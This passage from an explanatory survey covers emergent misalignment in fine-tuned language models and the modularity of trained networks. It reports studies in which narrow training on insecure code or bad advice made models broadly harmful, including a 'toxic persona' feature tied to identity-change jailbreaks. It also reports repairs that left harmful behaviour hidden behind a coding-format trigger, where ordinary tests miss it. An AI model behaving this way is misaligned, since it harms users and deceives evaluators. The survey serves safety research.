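Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model about every five steps during its 40 or so steps of training on insecure code. For each of the seven runs with significant misalignment, they found the latest point at which the insecure copy was not yet significantly more harmful than the secure one. By then, the models had learned on average 93 percent of what they would eventually learn about writing insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached 93 percent after only eight steps. Stopping at that latest point would have left more than a tenth of the task unlearned in two runs, where the models had learned 75 and 87 percent.

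They conclude that much of the misalignment comes from training past the point where the task is nearly complete. But a statistically insignificant change isn't necessarily zero, so some of the "safe" models may already have been slightly worse.

Early stopping worked much less well for medical advice. On average, the models became significantly more harmful after only about 39 percent of their total reduction in training loss. None reached 90 percent without becoming misaligned.

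In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. Among runs that learned the training data equally well, none was clearly less harmful than another. For bad advice, then, developers may be able to reduce the side effects only by teaching the model less of the task.

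Stopping training early can also leave a tendency toward harmful completions that ordinary tests miss. When a system prompt told Qwen3-235B to be evil or malicious, or mentioned insecure code, the early-stopped version gave harmful completions 43 to 48 percent of the time. The fully trained version did so 52 to 53 percent of the time, and the version trained on secure code 21 to 27 percent. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the "evil" prompt, its early-stopped version gave harmful completions 45 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the version trained on secure code.

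### A persona that many behaviors share

The leading explanation is that narrow training strengthens something like a character that the model had already learned from its pretraining text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for such a character in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a relative of MNEME's cross-coder, with 2.1 million features, and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They tested whether a feature caused the harmful behavior by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activity or subtracting it.

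Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most powerful, called the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a new identity. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. The paper's explanation is that strengthening a bad character lowers the training loss because it makes the model more likely to produce the bad code or bad advice in the training data, and that the same character also influences its answers on politics, money and other subjects.

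Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while a feature related to sarcasm did cause factual errors. "Persona" may therefore be shorthand for several overlapping features.

Later work found similar features in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent in well-behaved models by steering single features. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

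Nadaf went further and found the persona in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. Because the answers were identical, the difference in internal activity reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. The directions that captured this difference overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects.

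Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. Harmful answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers harmful. But removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on. This resembles the earlier case of two behaviors whose gradients point in nearly the same direction, where avoiding the side effect also prevents most of the intended change.

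Timing also mattered. Three attempts to edit the tendency out of the weights after fine-tuning all failed. In the most thorough attempt, nearly the same pattern of activity re-formed in the directions Nadaf had cleared.

### Is this vertical pleiotropy?

The persona account resembles vertical pleiotropy, in which one effect of a mutation causes the next. Nadaf's experiment is similar to the blood-pressure test for vertical pleiotropy, because it keeps the suspected intermediate step from changing. The broad harm disappeared when the persona was held out, which suggests that the training causes that harm through the persona.

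However, the narrow behavior (writing insecure code or giving bad advice) disappeared along with the broader harmful behavior, so both appear to depend on the persona. Learning the narrow behavior doesn't seem to cause the rest. If they do have a common cause, a developer who wants only the narrow behavior can't just block its effect on other behavior, and has to find another way for the model to produce it.

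This also suggests that a correction aimed at the shared cause should fix many behaviors at once. Such a correction worked only partly in the Llama-3.3-70B model trained on risky financial advice. Steering the model toward honesty reduced harmful answers from 40.7 percent to between 21 and 24 percent, depending on the method.

### Limits of the persona account

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the harm spreads too unevenly to be a change of character. They tested six models on 822 prompts and measured each prompt's distance from the training data in the original model's internal activity. The nearer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only instructed to be evil did not consistently show this pattern.

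The internal direction also varied with the training data. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice were very similar (cosine 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medical model reduced harmful answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3 percent. A correction based on one example of misalignment could therefore make another worse.

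These results are evidence against a single evil persona that switches on everywhere. They fit better with several shared features, each of which affects some prompts more than others. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, also found uneven effects in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Harm spread more easily to a new topic than to a new kind of task. For example, a model trained to give bad medical tutoring was more likely to give bad financial tutoring than to write bad critiques.

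Askin and colleagues also offer a possible reason why model size might matter. In an artificial language with six tasks, misalignment spread more widely across topics for tasks the model had learned well. Larger models usually learn tasks better, so a fault might spread further in them. But this part of the experiment used one small network, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Nadaf compared the persona's strength across model sizes.

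### Good data spreads too

If many behaviors share the same features, correcting one should also correct others. Wang and colleagues tested this on a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and gave harmful answers to a wide range of questions. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its harmful answers to 0.1 percent. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5 percent.

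Askin and colleagues checked this more systematically with 12 combinations of topic and task. They misaligned a model with bad data from one combination, then trained it on good answers from another. In most cases harmful answers became very rare, whichever combination the good answers came from. The effects of good data seem to spread even more evenly than those of bad data, perhaps because these models already had extensive training in good behavior.

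Such repairs can leave harmful behavior that the usual tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on another 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then passed the usual tests, but when they asked it to format its answers as Python text, 0.4 percent of its answers were harmful, about ten times the rate without the request. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers. Far more harmful behavior stayed hidden when they mixed ordinary conversation with the insecure code from the start. GPT-4o trained on 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary conversation gave harmful answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on ordinary questions but 25 percent of the time with the coding format.

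A repair can also seem more durable than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repaired a 14-billion-parameter model with about 40 examples of good financial advice, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again.

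### When spread is a side effect

Whether a change should spread beyond its original subject depends on what the developer wants. A developer who corrects a model's dangerous health advice probably wants the correction to reach dangerous financial advice as well. The harmful persona in Betley and colleagues' experiment is a side effect, because a request for flawed code does not include praise of Nazis. But both changes may spread through the same features, so a network that confined every change to its original subject would lose the useful spread too.

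A developer may want only part of the spread. In Schreiber and Goldstein's example, a model for training medical students might need to invent convincing bad advice as an exercise but grade the students' answers truthfully. Of their 12 models trained on reckless medical advice, seven became less truthful in general. For four of those seven, stopping training early would have avoided a significant loss of truthfulness while keeping at least 90 percent of the progress on the training data.

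A repair can also remove most of a model's broad harm while doing less to correct the narrow fault that started it. After Wang and colleagues' two repairs, the GPT-4o model trained on good health advice had lost nearly all of its broadly harmful behavior, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code.

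## How modular are trained networks, and does size matter?

Trained networks are partly modular. In large language models, the neurons that matter most for grammar, for arithmetic and logic, and for reasoning about people or objects mostly don't overlap. Switching off the most important neurons for one kind of task harms that kind far more than the others. But academic subjects don't seem to have neurons of their own, and every ability depends on a small set of shared neurons. Within a model family, there is no consistent sign that larger models are more or less modular. Size may instead affect how many modules a model has, since a separate group of neurons for a skill seems to form only when the model learns that skill.

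### Clustering the graph of weights

One way to look for modules is to treat a network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as lines between them, and search for groups with strong connections inside and weak connections outside. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, did this for networks that classify images. They ignored the sign of each weight, divided the neurons into 12 groups with a standard clustering algorithm, and calculated

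$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

For each group $X_i$, the numerator is the total strength of the connections leaving the group and the denominator is the total strength of all its neurons' connections, so the fraction is the share of connection strength that leaves the group. The score is 0 if no connections leave their group and 12 if they all do. Twelve equal groups chosen at random would score about 11, and the best groupings of simple untrained networks scored 10.2 to 10.4.

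Training usually lowered this score. But training also makes some weights much stronger than others, and uneven weights cluster a little even when arranged at random. So Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer many times and compared each trained network with its shuffled copies. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. A mid-sized network trained on smaller images usually wasn't, unless training included both dropout (switching off random neurons at each step) and pruning (removing the weakest connections).

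The task also made a difference. In one experiment, each image showed two digits side by side. When the network had to add the digits, it could process each half separately, as in the retina task that Clune and colleagues used to evolve modular networks. Networks trained on this task differed more in modularity from their shuffled copies than networks that always saw the same digit on both sides.

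Clustering uses only the weights, so it can miss what the groups do. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by switching off one group at a time and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. An unusually large number of the groups were very important, but the typical group was more important than a random one in some networks and less important in others. The neurons in a group also tended to respond to the same visual features but hardly ever to the same class of object, so a developer who wanted to correct how a network recognizes cats would be unlikely to find a cat module this way.

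### Masks that isolate a task

Neurons may also be the wrong unit to group into modules. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that two tasks can use the same neuron through different weights, so they looked for modules among individual weights.

Their method keeps the trained weights fixed and learns which ones a task needs. Each weight $w_i$ gets a switch $b_i$ of 0 or 1, and the network runs with $w_i b_i$ in place of $w_i$. Gradient descent adjusts the probability that each switch is on, using examples from only one task and a penalty for keeping weights. The weights that remain form the mask for that task. Reversing the mask deletes exactly those weights and shows whether the network can still perform other tasks without them.

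In one experiment, a network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both. The two operations used mostly separate weights in the middle layers and shared more at the input and output. In another, the network had to calculate two separate sums, $a + b$ and $c + d$. It could have used the same weights for both, but it learned addition twice:

| Network | Accuracy on the first sum after deleting its weights | Accuracy on the second sum |
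|---|---|---|
| Feedforward (data passes through once) | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM (processes its input in repeated steps) | 2% | 100% |

Csordás and colleagues concluded that networks tend to specialize but not to reuse what they have learned. If a network learns to do two sums separately, a developer could correct one without affecting the other, but would need two corrections for a fault that affected both.

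They also found weights in image classifiers that mattered for only one class, which seems to contradict the result that groups of neurons were not specific to classes. Both can be true if classes use the same neurons through different weights. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a similar contrast at a larger scale, where six tasks relied on the same components of a language model but on different neurons within them.

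A mask can be misleading because it shows one set of weights that is enough for a task, and the network may have others. Training a mask is also a form of learning, so it could produce a slightly different solution from the one the full network uses. Csordás and colleagues reduced this risk by letting the mask only keep or delete weights, not rescale them. The method also needs a switch for every weight, which would take a lot of computing resources in a large language model.

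### Forty-six tasks in six large models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind in language models. It tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. (Pengrui Han is not the Han of the Korean fine-tuning experiment.) The tasks belong to four domains taken from neuroscience, which rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

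Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributes to the right answer with

$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i - z_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

$z_i$ is the neuron's activity on the original prompt, $z_i'$ is its activity on the alternative, and $m$ is how strongly the model's output favors the original prompt's answer over the alternative's. A neuron scores highly only if its activity differs between the two prompts and that difference affects the answer. This is the same kind of approximation as the earlier formula for side effects, with neurons' activity in place of weights.

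For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest scores, about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons selected for both, divided by the number selected for either. The average overlap was 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. This means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23 percent of their top neurons, and two in different domains share about 6 percent.

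Overlap is only a correlation, so the researchers also performed ablations. They ran the model on one task while giving the top neurons of another task the values they would have had on the alternative prompt. Doing this for every pair of tasks produces an ablation matrix, in which each row shows which neurons were changed and each column shows which task suffered. In a perfectly modular network, all the damage would be within domains. The averages came close to that:

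| Domain of the ablated neurons | Points lost on other tasks in that domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All four | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Substituting values from the alternative prompt pushes the model toward a wrong answer, so it does more harm than removing a neuron's contribution. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, setting the neurons to zero caused a loss of 6.2 points within formal reasoning, instead of 32.9. The loss in other domains also fell, to 0.7 points, so formal reasoning still had the larger loss.

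The separation weakens as more neurons are included. The overlaps below are averages over the six models, and the ablation results are for the same Qwen model:

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Points lost, same domain | Points lost, different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
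| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Overlap within a domain is 5.4 times the overlap between domains with the strictest cutoff, but only 1.4 times with the loosest. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because larger sets overlap more by chance. The drop still matters for corrections, because ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly all of a model's weights and so probably affects far more than the most specialized neurons.

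Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, and that alone could make them activate the same neurons. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by prompt similarity, using several standard measures. None of these groupings matched the four domains nearly as well as grouping by shared neurons did. The researchers also analyzed GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters that could do most of the language tasks but almost none of the others. GPT-2 showed only a division between language and everything else, which suggests that the finer divisions depend on a model being able to do the tasks.

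### No neurons for biology

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) got a very different result for academic subjects in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, a study of three models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They measured each neuron's average activity on exam questions from four subject areas: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They then calculated each area's share of the total. A neuron equally active in all four areas would have 25 percent in each, and they called a neuron selective if one area had more than 60 percent.

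None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models passed that threshold, and 99 percent of them had a top share below about 39 percent. A simple classifier could still identify a question's subject from the model's internal activity more than 85 percent of the time, so the models represent the subject without having neurons dedicated to it.

When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the measurement with English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65 and 1.14 percent of neurons were selective. They then switched off the 2 percent of neurons with the strongest preference for each domain and compared how much worse the model predicted text with the effect of switching off the same number of random neurons. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats.

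| Model | Rise in the neurons' own domain | Rise in the other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.01 |

The correct token became about 6 times less likely in the smallest model and about 29 times in the largest, while the other domains were hardly affected. For academic subjects, the damage to a subject was never more than 2.4 times the damage to the others.

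The sets of neurons for different languages also overlapped by less than 0.3 percent. This is weaker evidence of modularity than it seems, because the selection method almost guarantees separate sets. A neuron with 60 percent of its activity on Chinese text can't also have 60 percent on Spanish. The sets for academic subjects overlapped by less than 1.7 percent, even though switching those neurons off showed little separation between the subjects.

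An ablation matrix can also make a network look more modular than it is, because it covers only the domains the researchers included. Armstrong and colleagues tested this with grade-school math problems written in English. Switching off the neurons that preferred code lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off random neurons. Switching off the English neurons had a comparable effect in only one model, a loss of 13 points. The test used only 150 problems, so the smaller differences mean little, but switching off the code neurons had a large effect in all three models. A developer who trusted the four-by-four matrix and removed a model's coding ability would probably damage its arithmetic as well. Han and colleagues' results also suggest this, since arithmetic and code shared many neurons in their larger models.

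The neurons that preferred Spanish or Chinese were mostly in the last layers, where a model turns its internal activity into words. A model could therefore represent a sentence's meaning the same way across languages in its middle layers but use separate neurons to put it into words. This would reconcile the separation between languages with Anthropic's finding that Claude uses the same internal features for smallness in several languages.

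### How both studies can be right

Han and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning, each tested largely in English, while Armstrong and colleagues found none for different academic subjects. The most obvious difference between the studies is what they compared. Adding numbers and inferring someone's feelings require different computations, but biology and history questions both require the model to read a sentence, recall a fact and choose an answer, so there is less reason for them to use different neurons.

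The researchers also measured different things. Suppose a neuron's activity is 10 on one version of an arithmetic problem and 6 on the other, but 8 on both versions of a question about feelings. Its average activity is 8 in each domain, so Armstrong and colleagues' method would show no preference. Han and colleagues' method could rank it among the most important neurons for arithmetic, because its activity changes with the answer, but would score it zero for the question about feelings. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on gradients might identify neurons that theirs missed. Han and colleagues mention an earlier study that chose neurons by their activity and got clear results for language but mixed results for reasoning.

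Two other differences could matter. Armstrong and colleagues switched off 2 percent of neurons, and at that level the separation between kinds of reasoning had already weakened in the larger models. Their models were also much smaller. Neither group tried the other's method on its own tasks, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute their results to the training text. Chinese, Spanish and code use largely different tokens, so training on one has little effect on the neurons for the others, while texts about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary. They conclude that separate groups of neurons form only where the training data was already separate at the token level. This seems plausible for languages but too strong as a general rule. Physical and social reasoning are both written in ordinary English, yet their neurons differed, and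 wording didn't fully explain why.

### Neurons that every task needs

Some neurons belong to no module because the whole model depends on them. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that were highly active on four prompts testing general knowledge, math, programming and several languages. They ranked the neurons active on all four and switched off more and more of them, starting from the top, until the model collapsed. The neurons switched off by that point, called "keystone" neurons, were typically fewer than 0.2 percent of the total.

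Switching off 90 of the more than one million neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model reduced its scores on all four kinds of test to zero. When the researchers switched off 90 random neurons instead, its score on the general knowledge exam stayed at 71 percent. Setting the original 90 neurons to their average activity, rather than zero, also caused a collapse. However, a score of zero on a multiple-choice exam is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model stopped giving usable answers rather than losing each ability separately.

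These neurons resemble the essential yeast genes that the surveys of pleiotropy excluded. Measurements of modularity in networks also tend to leave out widely shared neurons. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest average activity, because switching them off damages performance in every domain. Han and colleagues' method can miss such neurons unintentionally, because it gives a score of zero to any neuron whose activity is the same on both versions of a prompt, even if the model depends on it. Ji and colleagues found that keystone neurons have high and unusually steady activity, so this method may miss many of them.

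A network can therefore have distinct modules among its specialized neurons and still have a core where a change affects everything. The effect may depend on how the core is changed. Ji and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the keystone neurons preserved a model's other abilities better than fine-tuning the whole model, so a widely shared neuron isn't necessarily a bad place to make a carefully trained change.

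### Modules without borders

Modules in a language model are groups of neurons that work together, not regions of the network. In Han and colleagues' models, the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, with additional language neurons in the early layers. Armstrong and colleagues examined blocks of 128 neighboring neurons within layers. They hoped to save memory by storing the weights of unspecialized blocks with less precision, without harming performance in any language. But in all three models, every block contained some neurons specialized for one of the four domains.

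This mixing is less surprising given that the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Developers could rearrange the neurons, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. In the brain, position matters because long connections take more material and energy.

Because of this mixing, a correction that targets a layer or a matrix doesn't target a single module. A ROME edit, for example, changes nearly every weight in one matrix, including those that serve unrelated domains. Only the direction of the change can protect those domains. A method that chose individual neurons could avoid the problem, but only for behaviors that have neurons of their own.

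### When modules form

Modules seem to form very early in training. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) reports that, in language models, groups of neurons with different functions stabilize before the functions of individual neurons do.

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, followed the process by training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch and repeating Han and colleagues' attribution analysis on 14 tasks after each step of about 2 million tokens. The clearest pattern came from two grammar tasks, in which the model had to match words like "this" and "those" with regular or irregular nouns.

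These two tasks shared 15 percent of their top neurons before training, when all the weights were random. The comparable overlap with a third version of the task, which puts an adjective before the noun, was only about 3 percent. Overlap before training must come from the prompts and the network's design. Some of the overlap in trained models may come from the same sources, which is a reason to trust ablations more than overlap alone.

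The overlap then rose in two jumps, around step 19 and step 80, to between 53 and 61 percent. By step 80 the model had been trained on about 170 million tokens, well under 1 percent of a normal training run. The set of neurons that both tasks shared was much less stable than the amount of overlap. In the first 85 steps, 2,303 different neurons were in this set at some point, but only 165 of them were in it at both step 24 and step 80.

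No such group formed for physical reasoning. Tasks about floating, melting or bouncing overlapped with each other about as much as with unrelated tasks, except briefly around step 20. The model had also learned almost nothing about these physical tasks. This agrees with the GPT-2 result, but the evidence is from two training runs of one small model, and Li and Li stopped long before training would normally end. They also found physical tasks hard to compare between runs and methods, so the timing of any later groups is unknown.

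### Size within a single family

Armstrong and colleagues interpret the rise from 1.82 to 3.37 nats as an effect of scale, with larger models relying more heavily on their specialized neurons. But three different companies trained the three models on different text. Much of the rise may also come from one language. Switching off the Chinese neurons in Mistral-7B raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, so the model's other three domains must average about 1.6 nats, less than the smallest model's average over all four.

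Comparing models in the same family removes some of these differences. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three Qwen2.5 models in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, though they weren't testing the effect of size. They divided the models' neurons into groups, matched each group with the texts that activated it most, and measured how strongly those texts activated it. The table includes their results for k-means, a standard clustering method, with ten groups. The ratios from Han and colleagues compare results within a domain to results between domains, so higher values mean a more modular model.

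| Source | Family | Measure | From smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Mistral | Overlap ratio | 24B: 3.5, 123B: 4.3 |
| Han and colleagues | Mistral | Ablation ratio | 24B: 6.1, 123B: 8.5 |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Overlap ratio | 32B: 4.8, 72B: 4.1 |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Ablation ratio | 32B: 11.4, 72B: 11.2 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Activity within groups | 1.5B: 0.64, 3B: 0.75, 7B: 0.64 |
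| Ji and colleagues | Qwen3 | Share of keystone neurons | 0.6B: 0.24%, 8B: 0.01% |
| Ji and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Share of keystone neurons | 0.5B: 0.02%, 7B: 0.07% |

The larger Mistral model looks more modular than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen2.5 model looks slightly less modular than its smaller counterpart. The share of keystone neurons falls with size in one family and rises in another. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the two Mistral models belong to different generations and Han and colleagues tested each model only on the tasks it did well, from 35 to all 46 of them. A measure like Yu and colleagues' is also limited because a clustering method will divide any network into ten groups, whether or not it has ten modules.

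Li and Li report that a separate group for physical reasoning appears in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters but not in those with 410 million or 1.4 billion. This is weak evidence, because they rely on other people's analysis of the published models and give no measurements. If they are right, growth adds modules as a model learns new skills, without necessarily making the existing ones more or less separate. In the earlier calculations with Fisher's model, extra traits slowed adaptation much less when they came in separate modules.

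A better test would use one model family trained on the same text, as the Pythia models were, and include only tasks that every size can do. It would also need to count shared neurons, because a larger model could have cleaner modules and still depend on the same kind of fragile core.

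## Do more modular networks take corrections more cleanly?

More modular networks seem to take corrections more cleanly, at least when the correction removes a whole subject. In the most direct experiment, two of three unlearning methods did about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge when biology was well separated from it. That experiment covered one subject and one model size. Developers can build separation into a model, often with only modest extra computing power, but they usually have to decide in advance what to separate. Separation also helps less with faults that span several subjects.

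### How to train a model to keep biology apart

Wybitul and colleagues needed models that differed as little as possible except in how entangled biology was with other knowledge. They used selective gradient masking, a training method that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed in *Beyond Data Filtering* to remove dangerous knowledge.

The method reserves a small part of the network for biology before training starts. Each of the 16 layers in these models has 4,096 MLP neurons and 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The researchers reserved 64 of the neurons and one of the heads in each layer. They trained on English Wikipedia, where a classifier had labeled the topic of each article and biology made up about 3.7 percent of the text. The label determines what happens in training:

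| Articles | While the model reads them | Weights that change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | The whole network is active | Only the biology part |
| A random 10% of the others | The biology part is off | Everything except the biology part |
| The remaining 90% of the others | The whole network is active | All |

For a biology article, the algorithm computes the gradient as usual, then sets it to zero for every weight outside the biology part, so the rest of the network learns nothing from that article. In the second row, the algorithm trains the rest of the network to work without the biology part.

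Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on the same text, using masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training steps. Shilov and colleagues had deleted the biology part after training, but Wybitul and colleagues left it in place. They wanted to know how ordinary unlearning methods would perform on each model without information about the reserved part.

### Did masking reduce entanglement?

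To find out, the researchers ran passages on different subjects through each model and averaged the final layer's activity over each passage. Each passage becomes a point in space, and the passages on one subject form a cloud of points. The researchers compared the clouds in three ways. The first compares the spread within the clouds to the distance between them. The second compares the averages of two clouds after a transformation that lets the averages also reflect differences in shape. The third estimates how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other.

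Biology became more separate from other subjects on all three scores as masking increased. Most of the change came between 40 and 60 percent masking, so the models formed a more entangled group and a more separated group rather than six evenly spaced levels.

As a control, the researchers measured the distance between two sets of non-biology articles that masking treats identically. One set covered subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, and the other covered everything else. The two sets also moved apart, but three to four times less. They probably moved apart because medical articles contain some biology that the labels miss.

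### Four times less damage with two methods

Wybitul and colleagues then made each model unlearn biology with three methods. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text, most strongly for the words the model predicts most confidently, while training on other subjects. Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activity on biology text. Weight divergence regularization trains only on other subjects while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values.

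The table compares damage when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the model gave each correct token about a third less probability. A value of 4 means the damage was four times as large in the model trained without masking as in the most separated models.

| Method | Damage ratio, distant subjects | Damage ratio, subjects close to biology |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 | About 4 |
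| RMU | About 4 | No clear difference |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 | Small difference in the same direction |

The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent, where the results split into the same two groups as the entanglement scores. For weight divergence, the differences are within the margin of error. RMU did little damage to any of the models, about a hundredth as much as weight divergence, so a fourfold reduction hardly matters in practice. One of the more entangled models also did about as well under RMU as the separated ones.

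The last column matters because no method trained on the subjects close to biology, so nothing directly protected performance on them. A benefit is more useful if it extends to behaviors outside the retain set.

### Is entanglement the cause?

Earlier studies of entanglement kept the model fixed and varied the forget set or the unlearning method. But a forget set that overlaps more with the retained material may also be harder to forget for other reasons. Here the data and methods were the same for every model, and the researchers chose how much masking each one got. This is good evidence that something about the masked training reduced the damage.

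The result is weaker evidence that entanglement was the reason. Masking also gathers knowledge of biology into a small set of weights, and that alone might make it easier to remove. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that changing entanglement may also change other properties of the model. They also trained only one model at each level, so repeating the unlearning five times doesn't show how much two models trained in the same way would differ.

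All six models have 254 million parameters, so the experiment can't show whether larger models are more entangled or whether separation helps them as much. Biology is also unusually easy to separate because Wikipedia articles come with topic labels, while examples of a habit such as flattering the user don't.

### What does built-in separation cost?

Selective gradient masking slightly reduces general ability. After Shilov and colleagues deleted the biology part of their Wikipedia model, the model was about as good at other subjects as an ordinary model trained with 5 to 6 percent less computing power. But the removal was hard to reverse. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what it had lost, the same as a model trained without articles on biology or neighboring subjects. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 13 million.

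Some labels can be missing. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues isolated Spanish in a reserved part of a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model would from about one million tokens. Once the reserved part had learned Spanish from the labeled stories, unlabeled Spanish stories mostly changed that part too. Leakage into the rest of the network decreased as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, although the larger models also trained on more text.

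Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $E_1$ is the shared core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. The core is always on. A developer can switch off the virology module for the public and leave it on for a vaccine laboratory. Training one such model takes no more computing power than training an ordinary one, while training a separate model for each of five combinations of subjects would take five times as much. The model does need up to 10 percent more active parameters in its MLP layers. In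 a small test on children's stories, the core also ended up only as good as an ordinary model 94 percent of the way through training.

Removal looked more effective in larger models. As size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, models with the modules for the removed subjects switched off fell further behind ordinary models on those subjects, while the gap on retained subjects stayed small. But this may have little to do with modules, because models trained on text without those subjects showed the same trend. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general English from virology papers, which they could learn from any text, while larger models learn more virology, so removing it affects them more. The larger models also resisted retraining better, but the researchers retrained every size on about half a million tokens, which is a smaller share of a large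 model's training.

### Can a network be too modular?

Roland and colleagues can adjust how strictly their modules separate knowledge by changing how often specialist text updates the shared core. With more frequent updates, the model learns the specialist subject better, but switching off the module removes less of that knowledge. An older design called DEMix has a module for each subject and no shared core. It did poorly when some subjects had much less text than others, because each module had to learn basic English from its own subject's text alone. These results fit Hansen's view that the most evolvable organisms may have an intermediate level of integration.

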